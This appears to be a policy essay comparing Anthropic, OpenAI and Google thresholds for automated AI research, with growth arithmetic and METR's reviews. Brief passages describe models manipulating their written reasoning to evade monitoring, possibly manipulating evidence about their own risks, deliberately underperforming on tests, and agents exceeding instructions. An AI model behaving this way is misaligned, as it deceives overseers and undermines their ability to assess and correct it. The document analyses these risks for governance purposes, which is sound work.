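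This is a good objection to the claim that AI can do all of the research, but it is weaker against premise one, because a few people with good judgement can direct many agents. AI's judgement also appears to be improving, based on METR's tests of how well models design evaluations.

Nobody knows when the rest of AI research will be automated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions by March 2028. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple eight-parameter model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. A company's goal and a simple model are both weak evidence about the date. CSET also warns that there may be little data on how well AI does higher-level research tasks until shortly before full automation, so a lack of evidence that AI can lead research is weak evidence that full automation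 is far off.

### Whether automation speeds up progress

Automating most of the work may speed up the whole much less than one would expect. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the research and does it *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If the tasks have to happen one after another, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole speeds up about ninefold. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't speed it up more than tenfold, because the remaining tenth of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

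This is one reason eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Kwa argued in July 2026 that, based on Anthropic's figure, coding agents had somewhat more than doubled what individual researchers there could do. Anthropic also points out that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Participants at CSET's workshop often talked past one another because they imagined automation in different ways. CSET describes four:

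| Pattern | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of the work, and eventually all of it | Each improvement speeds up the next, and AI becomes far more capable than people |
| Fizzle | A growing share of the work | The extra research yields too little to keep compounding, and abilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | Only certain kinds of work | The tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest, and the pace stays manageable |
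| Expanding pie | Many tasks, though people keep finding new ones that AI can't do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. CSET found that new evidence might not settle the disagreement, because each side could explain away results that went against it. In 2025, for instance, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists could blame the software tools that connected models to computers.

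*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes current models as able to operate computers and graphical interfaces, as the optimists predicted. But a sceptic can reply that the tasks AI has learned so far are unusually easy to describe and score, so quick progress on them only means that AI reaches the next obstacle sooner. Neither camp would change its mind without a long record of AI overcoming such obstacles or failing to.

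#### Computing power and experiments

Computing power could be the next obstacle. AI research is largely experimental, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, provides some support for this objection, even though he strongly expects the current pace to continue into recursive self-improvement. He attributes AI progress mainly to growing computing power and writes that important advances in algorithms tend to go along with access to it. If so, adding researchers without adding chips would speed up progress less than proportionally.

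Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the main reply, which is that AI systems might become dramatically more capable through better software alone, running on existing chips. Developers can change software in a day, while new chips need factories. But finding better software also takes experiments, which need computing power, so computing power remains a limit, though a weaker one. Pachocki expects AI to improve hardware too, which would help over a longer period.

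#### When the loop sustains itself

Ideas can also become harder to find, because researchers usually make the easier discoveries first. Each further improvement then takes more work, so faster researchers may only maintain the old rate of progress.

Whether the feedback loop overcomes this is an economic question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) introduce a paper they co-wrote, which uses simple models to show how AI may accelerate AI research. Both work with METR, which wants to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow even faster after five years of rapid growth. METR's summary describes the central question as whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

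A bare-bones calculation with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose that each time AI doubles in ability, its research output rises by a factor *F*, and the next doubling takes *D* times as much research. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *D*/*F*

If *F* is 2, *D* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 9, about 7 and about 5 months. The loop sustains itself because AI's output grows faster than the difficulty. In theory, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, but in practice some limit would be reached first.

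If *D* is 3 instead, the next doublings take 18 months and then 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. A shortage of chips can also slow progress. If it reduces *F* from 2 to 1.3 while *D* stays at 1.5, the doubling time rises from 12 months to about 14 and then 16. Fairly small changes in two numbers that are hard to measure therefore determine whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down.

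The case for a risk tier doesn't depend on an explosion. If AI doubles the pace of research for three years and the effect then stops, the world still gets six years' worth of progress in three, and people have half as long to prepare for each new ability.

### Whether the speed outruns safeguards and institutions

Suppose a developer releases a new generation of models every 12 months and needs two months to test each one. If research goes five times as fast, a new generation is ready about every ten weeks. Testing then takes up most of the time between generations, so the developer has to test faster, test less or delay releases.

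The tests could also become less reliable. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, partly because models are getting better at manipulating it and can do more without writing anything down. Anthropic expects that once AI research is automated, AI systems might also do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. The company would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence about themselves.

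The best-known objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories and households had to reorganise around it. In their view, the speed of invention matters less than the speed of adoption, and institutions adapt in the time between the two.

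*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the blog Technologik, argues that even if models improve quickly, automating the economy still means getting through one practical bottleneck after another. On this view, people who expect recursive self-improvement to transform society very fast are in effect assuming that the whole economy can improve itself as quickly as the models do.

CSET gives technical reasons to expect a delay between the automation of AI companies and large effects elsewhere. A system that is excellent at AI research may still need a lot of data from another field before it is useful there. Many fields also depend on serial experimentation, in which researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. If AI can't get around these limits, governments could use the delay to respond.

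This objection is strong against predictions that the whole economy will change within months, but much weaker against premise three, because some of the worst harms don't require wide adoption. A criminal group needs only one working copy of a model, even if a hospital takes years to reorganise around AI. An AI company can also start using its newest model for research before anyone else has access to it. CSET describes a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company.

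A better reason for optimism is that developers can choose to slow down. For two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Good monitoring is expensive, though. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

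Competition makes such choices harder. CSET expects competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common. Premise three therefore depends more on whether companies will accept falling behind than on how fast AI research could go.

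### Whether the harm is severe and hard to reverse

Faster AI research would help defenders as well as attackers. Pachocki considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, defend against rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. If defence keeps up, very fast progress could leave the world safer.

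But somebody has to put the defence in place. A model may find and fix a flaw in a minute, but a water company still has to install the update, and an attacker needs only one company that hasn't. A new vaccine also has to go through trials and manufacturing. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring also slows defence, which usually depends on many organisations changing what they do, while an attack may depend on only one person. Anyone who relies on both objections has to explain why society would be slow to adopt AI in general but quick to adopt it for defence.

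Developers can partly compensate by giving defenders the best models first. Pachocki thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems against AI that is becoming superhuman at breaking into them.

Better defences against weapons and hackers would also do little to prevent some of the harms that worry developers. Pachocki warns of an extreme concentration of power if a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. CSET argues that outsiders lose influence over how a company manages the risks if the gap widens between its internal systems and the ones it releases. These harms are hard to reverse because the people who would want to reverse them lose the means to do so.

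The fourth premise is the least certain. The amount of harm depends on which abilities arrive first and who has them, and nobody can predict either very well. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of disaster, but a weak reason to go without a threshold, because a developer that waited to see which ability caused trouble would have even less time to prepare.

### Whether agency is a tier or a factor

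The frameworks mostly treat agency as something that raises other risks. Google lists agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding as "cross-cutting" capabilities that it evaluates when assessing risks. OpenAI includes agency in the thresholds for other abilities. For example, it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity partly because of the model's independence.

There is a good argument against giving agency a tier of its own. An agent that can work alone for a week on a company's accounts is useful and not especially dangerous. If the same agent can also break into well-defended computers, its ability to work alone makes the danger much greater. A separate tier for agency would flag both agents, and it would flag nearly every leading model, since nearly all of them now work as agents.

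But an agent can also be dangerous without any special skill in weapons, hacking or research, for example if it runs part of a power grid. OpenAI's category for autonomous replication covers severe harm that a model could cause without using any of the abilities the company tracks elsewhere. OpenAI plans to make this a Tracked Category.

Pachocki also expects the boundary between misuse and misalignment to blur as AI gains more agency. An agent that someone has trained and instructed to do harm may act more maliciously than that person intended. If a criminal tells an agent to steal from one bank and it attacks the whole payment system, the result is partly misuse and partly misalignment. A framework with separate safeguards for misuse and misalignment could miss such a case.

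It therefore makes most sense to treat agency as a factor with stated levels. A developer would then apply stronger safeguards to a model that can work alone for longer, even if its dangerous skills are the same. OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control partly do this, but only for agents that can also evade oversight. The company said in April 2025 that it would decide how long-range autonomy should affect its safeguards "as this category matures". The longest time horizon METR has measured for an AI model has since reached about a working week.

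### Why Anthropic tests only AI research

Anthropic's threshold covers research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. A country that automated robotics research, for instance, might soon have factories that its rivals couldn't match. But Anthropic's evaluations currently cover only AI research.

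Anthropic singles out AI research partly for practical reasons. The work probably suits current models, and Anthropic finds it easier to assess than other fields. It employs many AI researchers, so it can compare a model's work with theirs and see whether its own progress is speeding up. To test a model on energy research, a developer would need engineers, laboratories and a lot of time. Google relies on similar information about AI research, because it doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into the field than it does.

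Weapons research has the added problem of secrecy. OpenAI moved nuclear risks to its Research Categories partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The same is presumably true of much other military research.

Anthropic's second reason is that automated AI research could quickly bring about all the other threats. When the company introduced its AI research threshold in 2024, it also suggested that this ability might be an early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. If AI can automate AI research before it can automate other research, one test for that ability can replace separate tests for each field.

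Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed about whether AI research will be automated before other fields. Some found it self-evident that AI capable of automating AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought it would fall far short in other fields unless someone paid to gather data and adapt it. If the second group is right, Anthropic's test would give plenty of warning about energy research, where experiments are slow and physical.

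The more worrying possibility is that AI reaches the top of another field before it reaches the top of AI research. For example, a company could train a model specifically to design drones, and a test of AI research ability would not detect that skill. Mathematics is already a harmless example, since AI systems have solved some of its most famous problems while people still direct the research at AI companies.

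AI research is a sensible field to test first, but Anthropic's reasons don't justify testing only that field indefinitely. Robotics would be a good second choice. Researchers can already train AI on many robotics tasks in simulation, so slow physical experiments may not delay progress long enough to give much warning.

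## How each framework defines the threshold for automated AI research

A developer can define a threshold for automated AI research by what its models can do or by how much they speed up AI progress. All three main frameworks use both kinds of test.

| Developer | Level | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacement | Models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost |
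| Anthropic | Doubling | Aggregate AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of automated research or engineering |
| OpenAI | High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical: superhuman agent | The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" |
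| OpenAI | Critical: fivefold pace | The model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" |
| Google | Acceleration level 1 | Google has used the model to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates |
| Google | Automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

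Anthropic has a single threshold, and either replacement or doubling is enough to meet it. OpenAI has two tests for its Critical threshold, and meeting either one is also enough.

Anthropic's doubling test has four conditions:

- Progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI.
- It is also twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
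- Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can declare the threshold met before the doubling happens. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing from November in which Anthropic relied on this wording to declare the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

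The cost limits differ too. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers, and AI could do all their work for $4 billion. That is within Anthropic's limit but is not the "approximately comparable" cost that Google requires.

Google's phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. If it means every team, the threshold is close to Anthropic's replacement test. If it means at least one team, a model could meet the threshold by automating a small group that tunes training software. Google probably means every team, since it recommends much stronger security at this level than at the acceleration level.

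OpenAI describes its Critical threshold as "fully automated AI R&D", but a company could reach the fivefold pace with people still involved. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3. In that example, the faster pace shortens the step to four weeks, which implies that it originally took about 20.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate much more than doubles a year's gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Anthropic calls the combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 a 9× "effective scaleup".

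Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. The two ninefold gains multiply, so the total gain is 9 × 9 = 81, not 9 × 2 = 18.

The general rule, with *g* for the gain in a normal year and *k* for how many times faster progress has become, is:

gain in a year = *g*ᵏ

When *g* is 9, a yearly gain of 18 corresponds to a *k* of only about 1.3, meaning progress would be about 30% faster. If OpenAI's fivefold pace lasted a whole year, the gain would be 9⁵, or about 59,000. OpenAI doesn't measure progress this way, but the figure illustrates how far apart "twice as fast" and "five times as fast" are.

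The effective scale of training doubles about every 3.8 months if it grows 9× a year, and every 1.9 months if it grows 81× a year.

### Why doubling researchers' productivity is a lower bar

Anthropic's example also helps to show how far a doubling of researchers' productivity falls short of a doubling of progress.

Suppose computing power and better algorithms each contribute a threefold gain per year, for a total gain of 3 × 3 = 9. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, algorithms improve at most twice as fast, so their yearly gain rises from 3 to 3² = 9. Computing power still triples, so the total gain becomes 3 × 9 = 27. Overall progress is then only 1.5 times as fast, because half of the original progress came from extra computing power, which the researchers' higher productivity doesn't affect.

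Even this is optimistic, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If the pace of algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' output and their computing power, doubling their output alone multiplies the pace by √2, or about 1.4. Algorithms would then improve about 4.7-fold in a year, the total gain would be about 14-fold, and overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast.

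If computing power still tripled, the company would need a 27-fold gain from algorithms to reach 81. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before. Under the square-root assumption, researchers would have to be nine times as productive.

The square root is a guess. But as long as some progress comes from growth in computing power that AI doesn't speed up, researchers have to become more than twice as productive to double progress. Anthropic could therefore be well below its threshold even if, as Kwa estimated, coding agents had somewhat more than doubled what its individual researchers could do.

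### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times since it first added one in October 2024.

| Version | Test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025), AI R&D-4 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | A junior employee |
| 2.1 (March 2025), AI R&D-5 | A model can cause two years' worth of growth in effective training compute in one year | The average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 |
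| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The pace expected without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same as in 3.1, but further acceleration has to seem likely rather than merely possible | The pace expected without significant AI contributions, and also the fastest sustained pace seen without them |

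#### March 2025: two levels and a checkpoint

Anthropic's March 2025 version was the most specific. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year, multiplying a 4.2-fold increase in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and an informal estimate of a threefold gain from improvements made after the main training. Doubling that pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 35², which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold. The measure applied to the world's most capable model, whichever company had made it.

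That version also required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was below it. For the AI research thresholds, Anthropic could do this by showing that the model was unable to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR measured the same model's time horizon at about 12 hours that month, so it had probably passed the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint.

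#### Version 3.0: one level, with no number

Two weeks after that decision, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4. The remaining threshold is much harder to meet, because a model that can replace a junior researcher may be far from doubling the pace of AI progress. AI R&D-4 had required a written case that misaligned models posed acceptable risks, and version 3.0 asked for a similar argument once AI systems had enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage.

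Anthropic also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, if the company was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it. Under version 3.0, the threshold applied "at the point where we determine" that a model could compress two years of progress into one, so the company now has to reach a positive conclusion. This probably matters more than any of the changes to the numbers, because in most difficult cases nobody can be sure.

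The new sentence was ambiguous, which made the threshold easier to meet in one respect. Anthropic later explained that readers could take "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar.

#### Version 3.1: a new baseline

In April, Anthropic ruled out interpreting the threshold as a measure of productivity, which made it harder to meet than it was under that interpretation. Anthropic also required automation to be a plausible cause of the faster progress, so a company that doubled its progress only by buying chips would not meet the threshold.

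Other changes made the threshold easier to meet. Under the added replacement test, a model can qualify even if it doesn't meet the doubling test. If a shortage of chips is holding back research, for example, AI could replace every researcher without progress doubling.

The new baseline also made the threshold easier to meet in some circumstances. Anthropic had previously compared progress with a fixed period in the past, but in version 3.1 it used the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Progress no faster than in previous years could now count as doubled if it would otherwise have slowed down. However, Anthropic has to estimate this new baseline, whereas people can look up what happened in a fixed past period.

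#### Version 3.4: faster than ever before

In July, Anthropic changed its threshold so that AI no longer meets it just by keeping progress from slowing. Suppose progress used to run at 9× a year and would have fallen to 3× because chips are scarce, but AI keeps it at 9×. Since 9 is 3², progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which is what version 3.1 required. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as its fastest earlier rate, which here means 81× a year, so the company in this example would fall far short.

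Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect steady progress to continue. Anthropic also changed the final condition from further acceleration that "could" happen to further acceleration that "seems likely".

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense if the only concern is runaway progress. But a company in this position already relies on AI for much of its research, while a chip shortage slows progress and hides AI's contribution. If the shortage ended, progress could speed up sharply, and the company would have had no warning from the threshold.

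Overall, the threshold is harder to meet than it was in March 2025. The main exceptions are the replacement test and Anthropic's freedom to act on its expectations, though AI R&D-5 already allowed for projected growth. The threshold is also harder for outsiders to apply. Under the earlier wording, they could try to estimate whether the leading model's effective compute had grown 1,000-fold in a year, but they now have little chance of working out how fast Anthropic thinks AI would have progressed without AI's help.

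### One company under all three frameworks

Suppose a company's models improved 9-fold in 2024, the fastest yearly pace it ever sustained without much help from AI, and nothing suggests that pace would have changed. Over the past year its models improved 81-fold. Staff and computing power grew as usual, and nearly all of the extra progress came from AI agents that wrote code, ran experiments and proposed ideas. People still choose the research questions and decide which results to build on.

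| Threshold | Does the company meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Probably not | People still do an essential part of the research |
| Anthropic, doubling | Probably | Progress has doubled because of AI, but further acceleration also has to seem likely |
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly | AI is contributing more than an assistant for each researcher would |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman agent | Too vague to tell | OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman" |
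| OpenAI, Critical: fivefold pace | No | Progress is twice as fast as in 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | Yes, on any ordinary reading | A doubling is a substantial acceleration |
| Google, automation | No, or too vague to tell | It depends on what "any team" means |

Whether Anthropic meets its replacement test depends on why people still set the research direction. If the models choose bad research questions, they can't replace the staff. But if they would choose well and the company prefers to keep people in charge, it may meet the test, because the test concerns what models "would be able to" do.

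Anthropic's doubling test also requires a forecast of whether the acceleration will continue, and two careful people with the same data could disagree about that. The doubling may be a one-off gain if the agents have taken over all the coding and can do little else, but more acceleration is likely if they are also getting better at choosing questions.

AI that has doubled the pace of research progress most clearly exceeds OpenAI's High level, which is equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant. Those assistants would at most double the number of people doing the research, and doubling the people generally less than doubles the progress.

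OpenAI's framework provides no way to determine whether an agent is a superhuman research scientist if it beats every human researcher at answering a given question but is worse than an average one at choosing the question.

Google's acceleration level is easy to apply here only because the speed-up is so large. If the company's progress were 30% faster, it would be unclear whether that counted as "substantially" faster. Google also doesn't specify which years count as historical.

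So this company would probably have crossed Anthropic's only threshold for automated research, but only the lower of the two thresholds in OpenAI's framework and in Google's. A claim that a developer has "reached the threshold for automated AI research" is therefore unclear unless it names the framework.

### Whether OpenAI's Critical level comes too late

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's wording is *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 LessWrong post. It argues that the Critical level comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it.

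The first argument concerns how much progress a company would make before it meets the test. At five times the old pace, the company would make two and a half years of progress if "several months" means six, or 15 months if it means three. The post estimates roughly three years. The total could easily be higher, since the pace would presumably take a while to reach five times the old one and might keep rising after that. The post also dismisses the superhuman agent as a warning sign, because a warning comes too late to be much use once a model is better at AI research than the best people.

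OpenAI's framework has a High threshold that comes before Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, judged that the High threshold was not set too high and that models below it "aren't scary in this category". The framework also calls for "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the company can take precautions before they do.

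These points weaken the criticism but don't refute it, because High and Critical are so far apart. A company is at High if its researchers each have a good AI assistant, and it is still at High if its progress is four times as fast as in 2024. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development only at Critical. Adding a level in between, at double or triple the 2024 pace, would clearly improve the framework.

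The LessWrong post contrasts OpenAI's fivefold test with Anthropic's twofold one. That difference matters, but the word "expect" in Anthropic's test may matter more, because it lets Anthropic act earlier, on a forecast. If Anthropic had to observe a doubled pace for a full year, two years' worth of progress would pass before the test was met, which is not much better than the two and a half years' worth under OpenAI's test. OpenAI could remove much of this delay by adding "expect" to its own test.

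#### Whether anyone can measure it

OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. The LessWrong post adds that even the best-measured trend is very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly pre-training algorithms become more efficient has a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Many recent gains come from later stages of training, where researchers measure progress even less precisely.

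The post concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already fall within the measurement error, which seems too strong. If algorithms double in efficiency every nine months, a fivefold speed-up would cut the doubling time to less than two months, well outside Epoch AI's range. A twofold speed-up would cut it to 4.5 months, just inside the range. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold than for OpenAI's fivefold one. A lower threshold gives more warning, but a smaller speed-up is harder to tell apart from noise.

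#### Who decides

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. According to the LessWrong post, outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for deliberately underperforming on tests, but none tested it for self-improvement.

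This means that the company itself decides whether it has to stop, even though it has a strong commercial interest in continuing. The other two developers have similar arrangements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, have the final say on the company's risk assessments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Google's framework as relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

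Anthropic requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is over the AI research threshold. An outsider who thinks Anthropic has wrongly placed a model below the threshold cannot demand a review under this rule, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can ask for one.

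Anthropic went further than its policy requires by giving METR internal data for its review of the risks from automated research. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. An outside group was able to examine a company's internal evidence and publicly raise this possibility, which is a good argument for making such reviews compulsory.

#### A red line at two months

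The LessWrong post proposes that OpenAI should instead halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, and that an independent body should decide when that has happened. The post bases this threshold on its estimate that a good researcher takes about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept, but acknowledges that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

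In May, the post expected models to take roughly two years to reach a two-month time horizon. If two months means about 340 hours of work, they may reach it sooner. METR's longest measured horizon was about 40 hours in November, and if it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 340 hours about 11 months later.

The proposed threshold's main advantage is that outsiders could check it. But METR's tasks are tidier than real research, and its estimates become less reliable as time horizons grow. A model could also cross the threshold without speeding up AI progress much, for example if computing power were scarce. The threshold is therefore a good trigger for outside scrutiny but a questionable one for an automatic halt.

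### The case for thresholds based on outcomes

A time horizon measures a model's ability, while Anthropic's doubling test, OpenAI's fivefold pace and Google's acceleration level measure outcomes. There are good reasons to use outcome tests, but they detect a change only after it has happened, and OpenAI calls the fivefold pace a "lagging indicator" in its framework.

The most important reason to use an outcome test, which measures the pace of AI progress, is that the danger is the speed itself. If a model does very well on every research test but AI progress doesn't speed up, people have as much time to prepare as before. Unlike METR's older tasks, an outcome test also can't become too easy for the models.

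Measuring outcomes also captures the effect of a whole system. Google expects acceleration to come from models that people have built into their workflows, rather than from a model alone. Testing a model by itself could miss the effect of a thousand copies working together with good tools. And if a model deliberately did badly on a test of research skill but worked normally otherwise, the company's faster progress could still reveal the model's ability.

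Apart from lateness, the main difficulty is telling how much of any acceleration is due to AI, because developers are also buying more chips and hiring more people as they automate. Anthropic sensibly requires only that automation be a plausible cause. A company that had to prove that AI was the cause would probably never meet the threshold.

Outcomes are also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a model can test it, but only the developer knows how fast its unreleased models are improving and how it is using them.

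Developers therefore need both an ability test set low enough to give early warning and an outcome test to catch what the ability test misses. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 came closest, with one threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another for doubling the pace of AI progress. The current version also has both kinds of test, but its ability test requires models that could replace the entire research staff, a threshold far too high to give early warning. Anthropic acknowledges that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

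### Other developers

METR counted twelve AI developers with published safety policies in a comparison made when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was current. Not all of these policies cover AI research. Amazon's February 2025 framework sets its threshold for automated AI research and development at the point where AI could replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models. Microsoft's framework from the same month includes AI research under "advanced autonomy", its category for models that complete expert-level tasks by themselves. Meta's framework, also from that month, set thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

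## Whether the threshold for automated AI research has been reached

Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. The relevant threshold is Anthropic's doubling test, which is met when AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of automated research. By November 2026, Anthropic was close enough to this threshold for well-informed people to disagree about whether the company had already passed it.

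### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

The most direct approach is to give a model research tasks and count how many it completes. This stops working once models complete nearly all of them, a problem Kinniment and colleagues ran into in November. A high score also doesn't mean that research is going faster, because the company may be slow to use the model.

Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure, and their speed by 3. They estimated that the multiplier for value was 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

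Answers like these are hard to interpret because people mean different things by "productive". Anthropic associated its Mythos model with a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read straightforwardly, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, from coding to meetings. Redwood Research thought a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee might still answer "four times" but mean only that they can now write a program in one hour instead of four.

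Companies can also count what their staff produce. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the estimate. It assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, eight times as much code is only about 2.7 times as much software.

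The broadest measure is a trend across many benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes models it hasn't released. If new models' scores start to climb faster, capabilities are improving faster, at least on the kinds of tasks in the tests. This trend comes closest to measuring what Anthropic's threshold is about, but its slope depends on which models and tests are included and doesn't show why progress sped up.

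### February 2026: a "very low" risk

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the argument relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

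In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

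METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. A company that checks only for full automation could miss most of the acceleration. METR later found partial automation at Anthropic.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. By then it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. So the rating was probably right, but part of the support for it came from months of experience that Anthropic didn't have when it released the model.

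METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, as well as other evidence that could give earlier warning.

### August 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk as low instead of very low. In the public version, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this was probably too high, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

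METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as roughly two. This criticism is fair because, although the public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, that estimate was just below the threshold of two, so the uncertainty was the most important thing for readers to know.

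In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, even though it thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if a company can reach it while the risk is still low.

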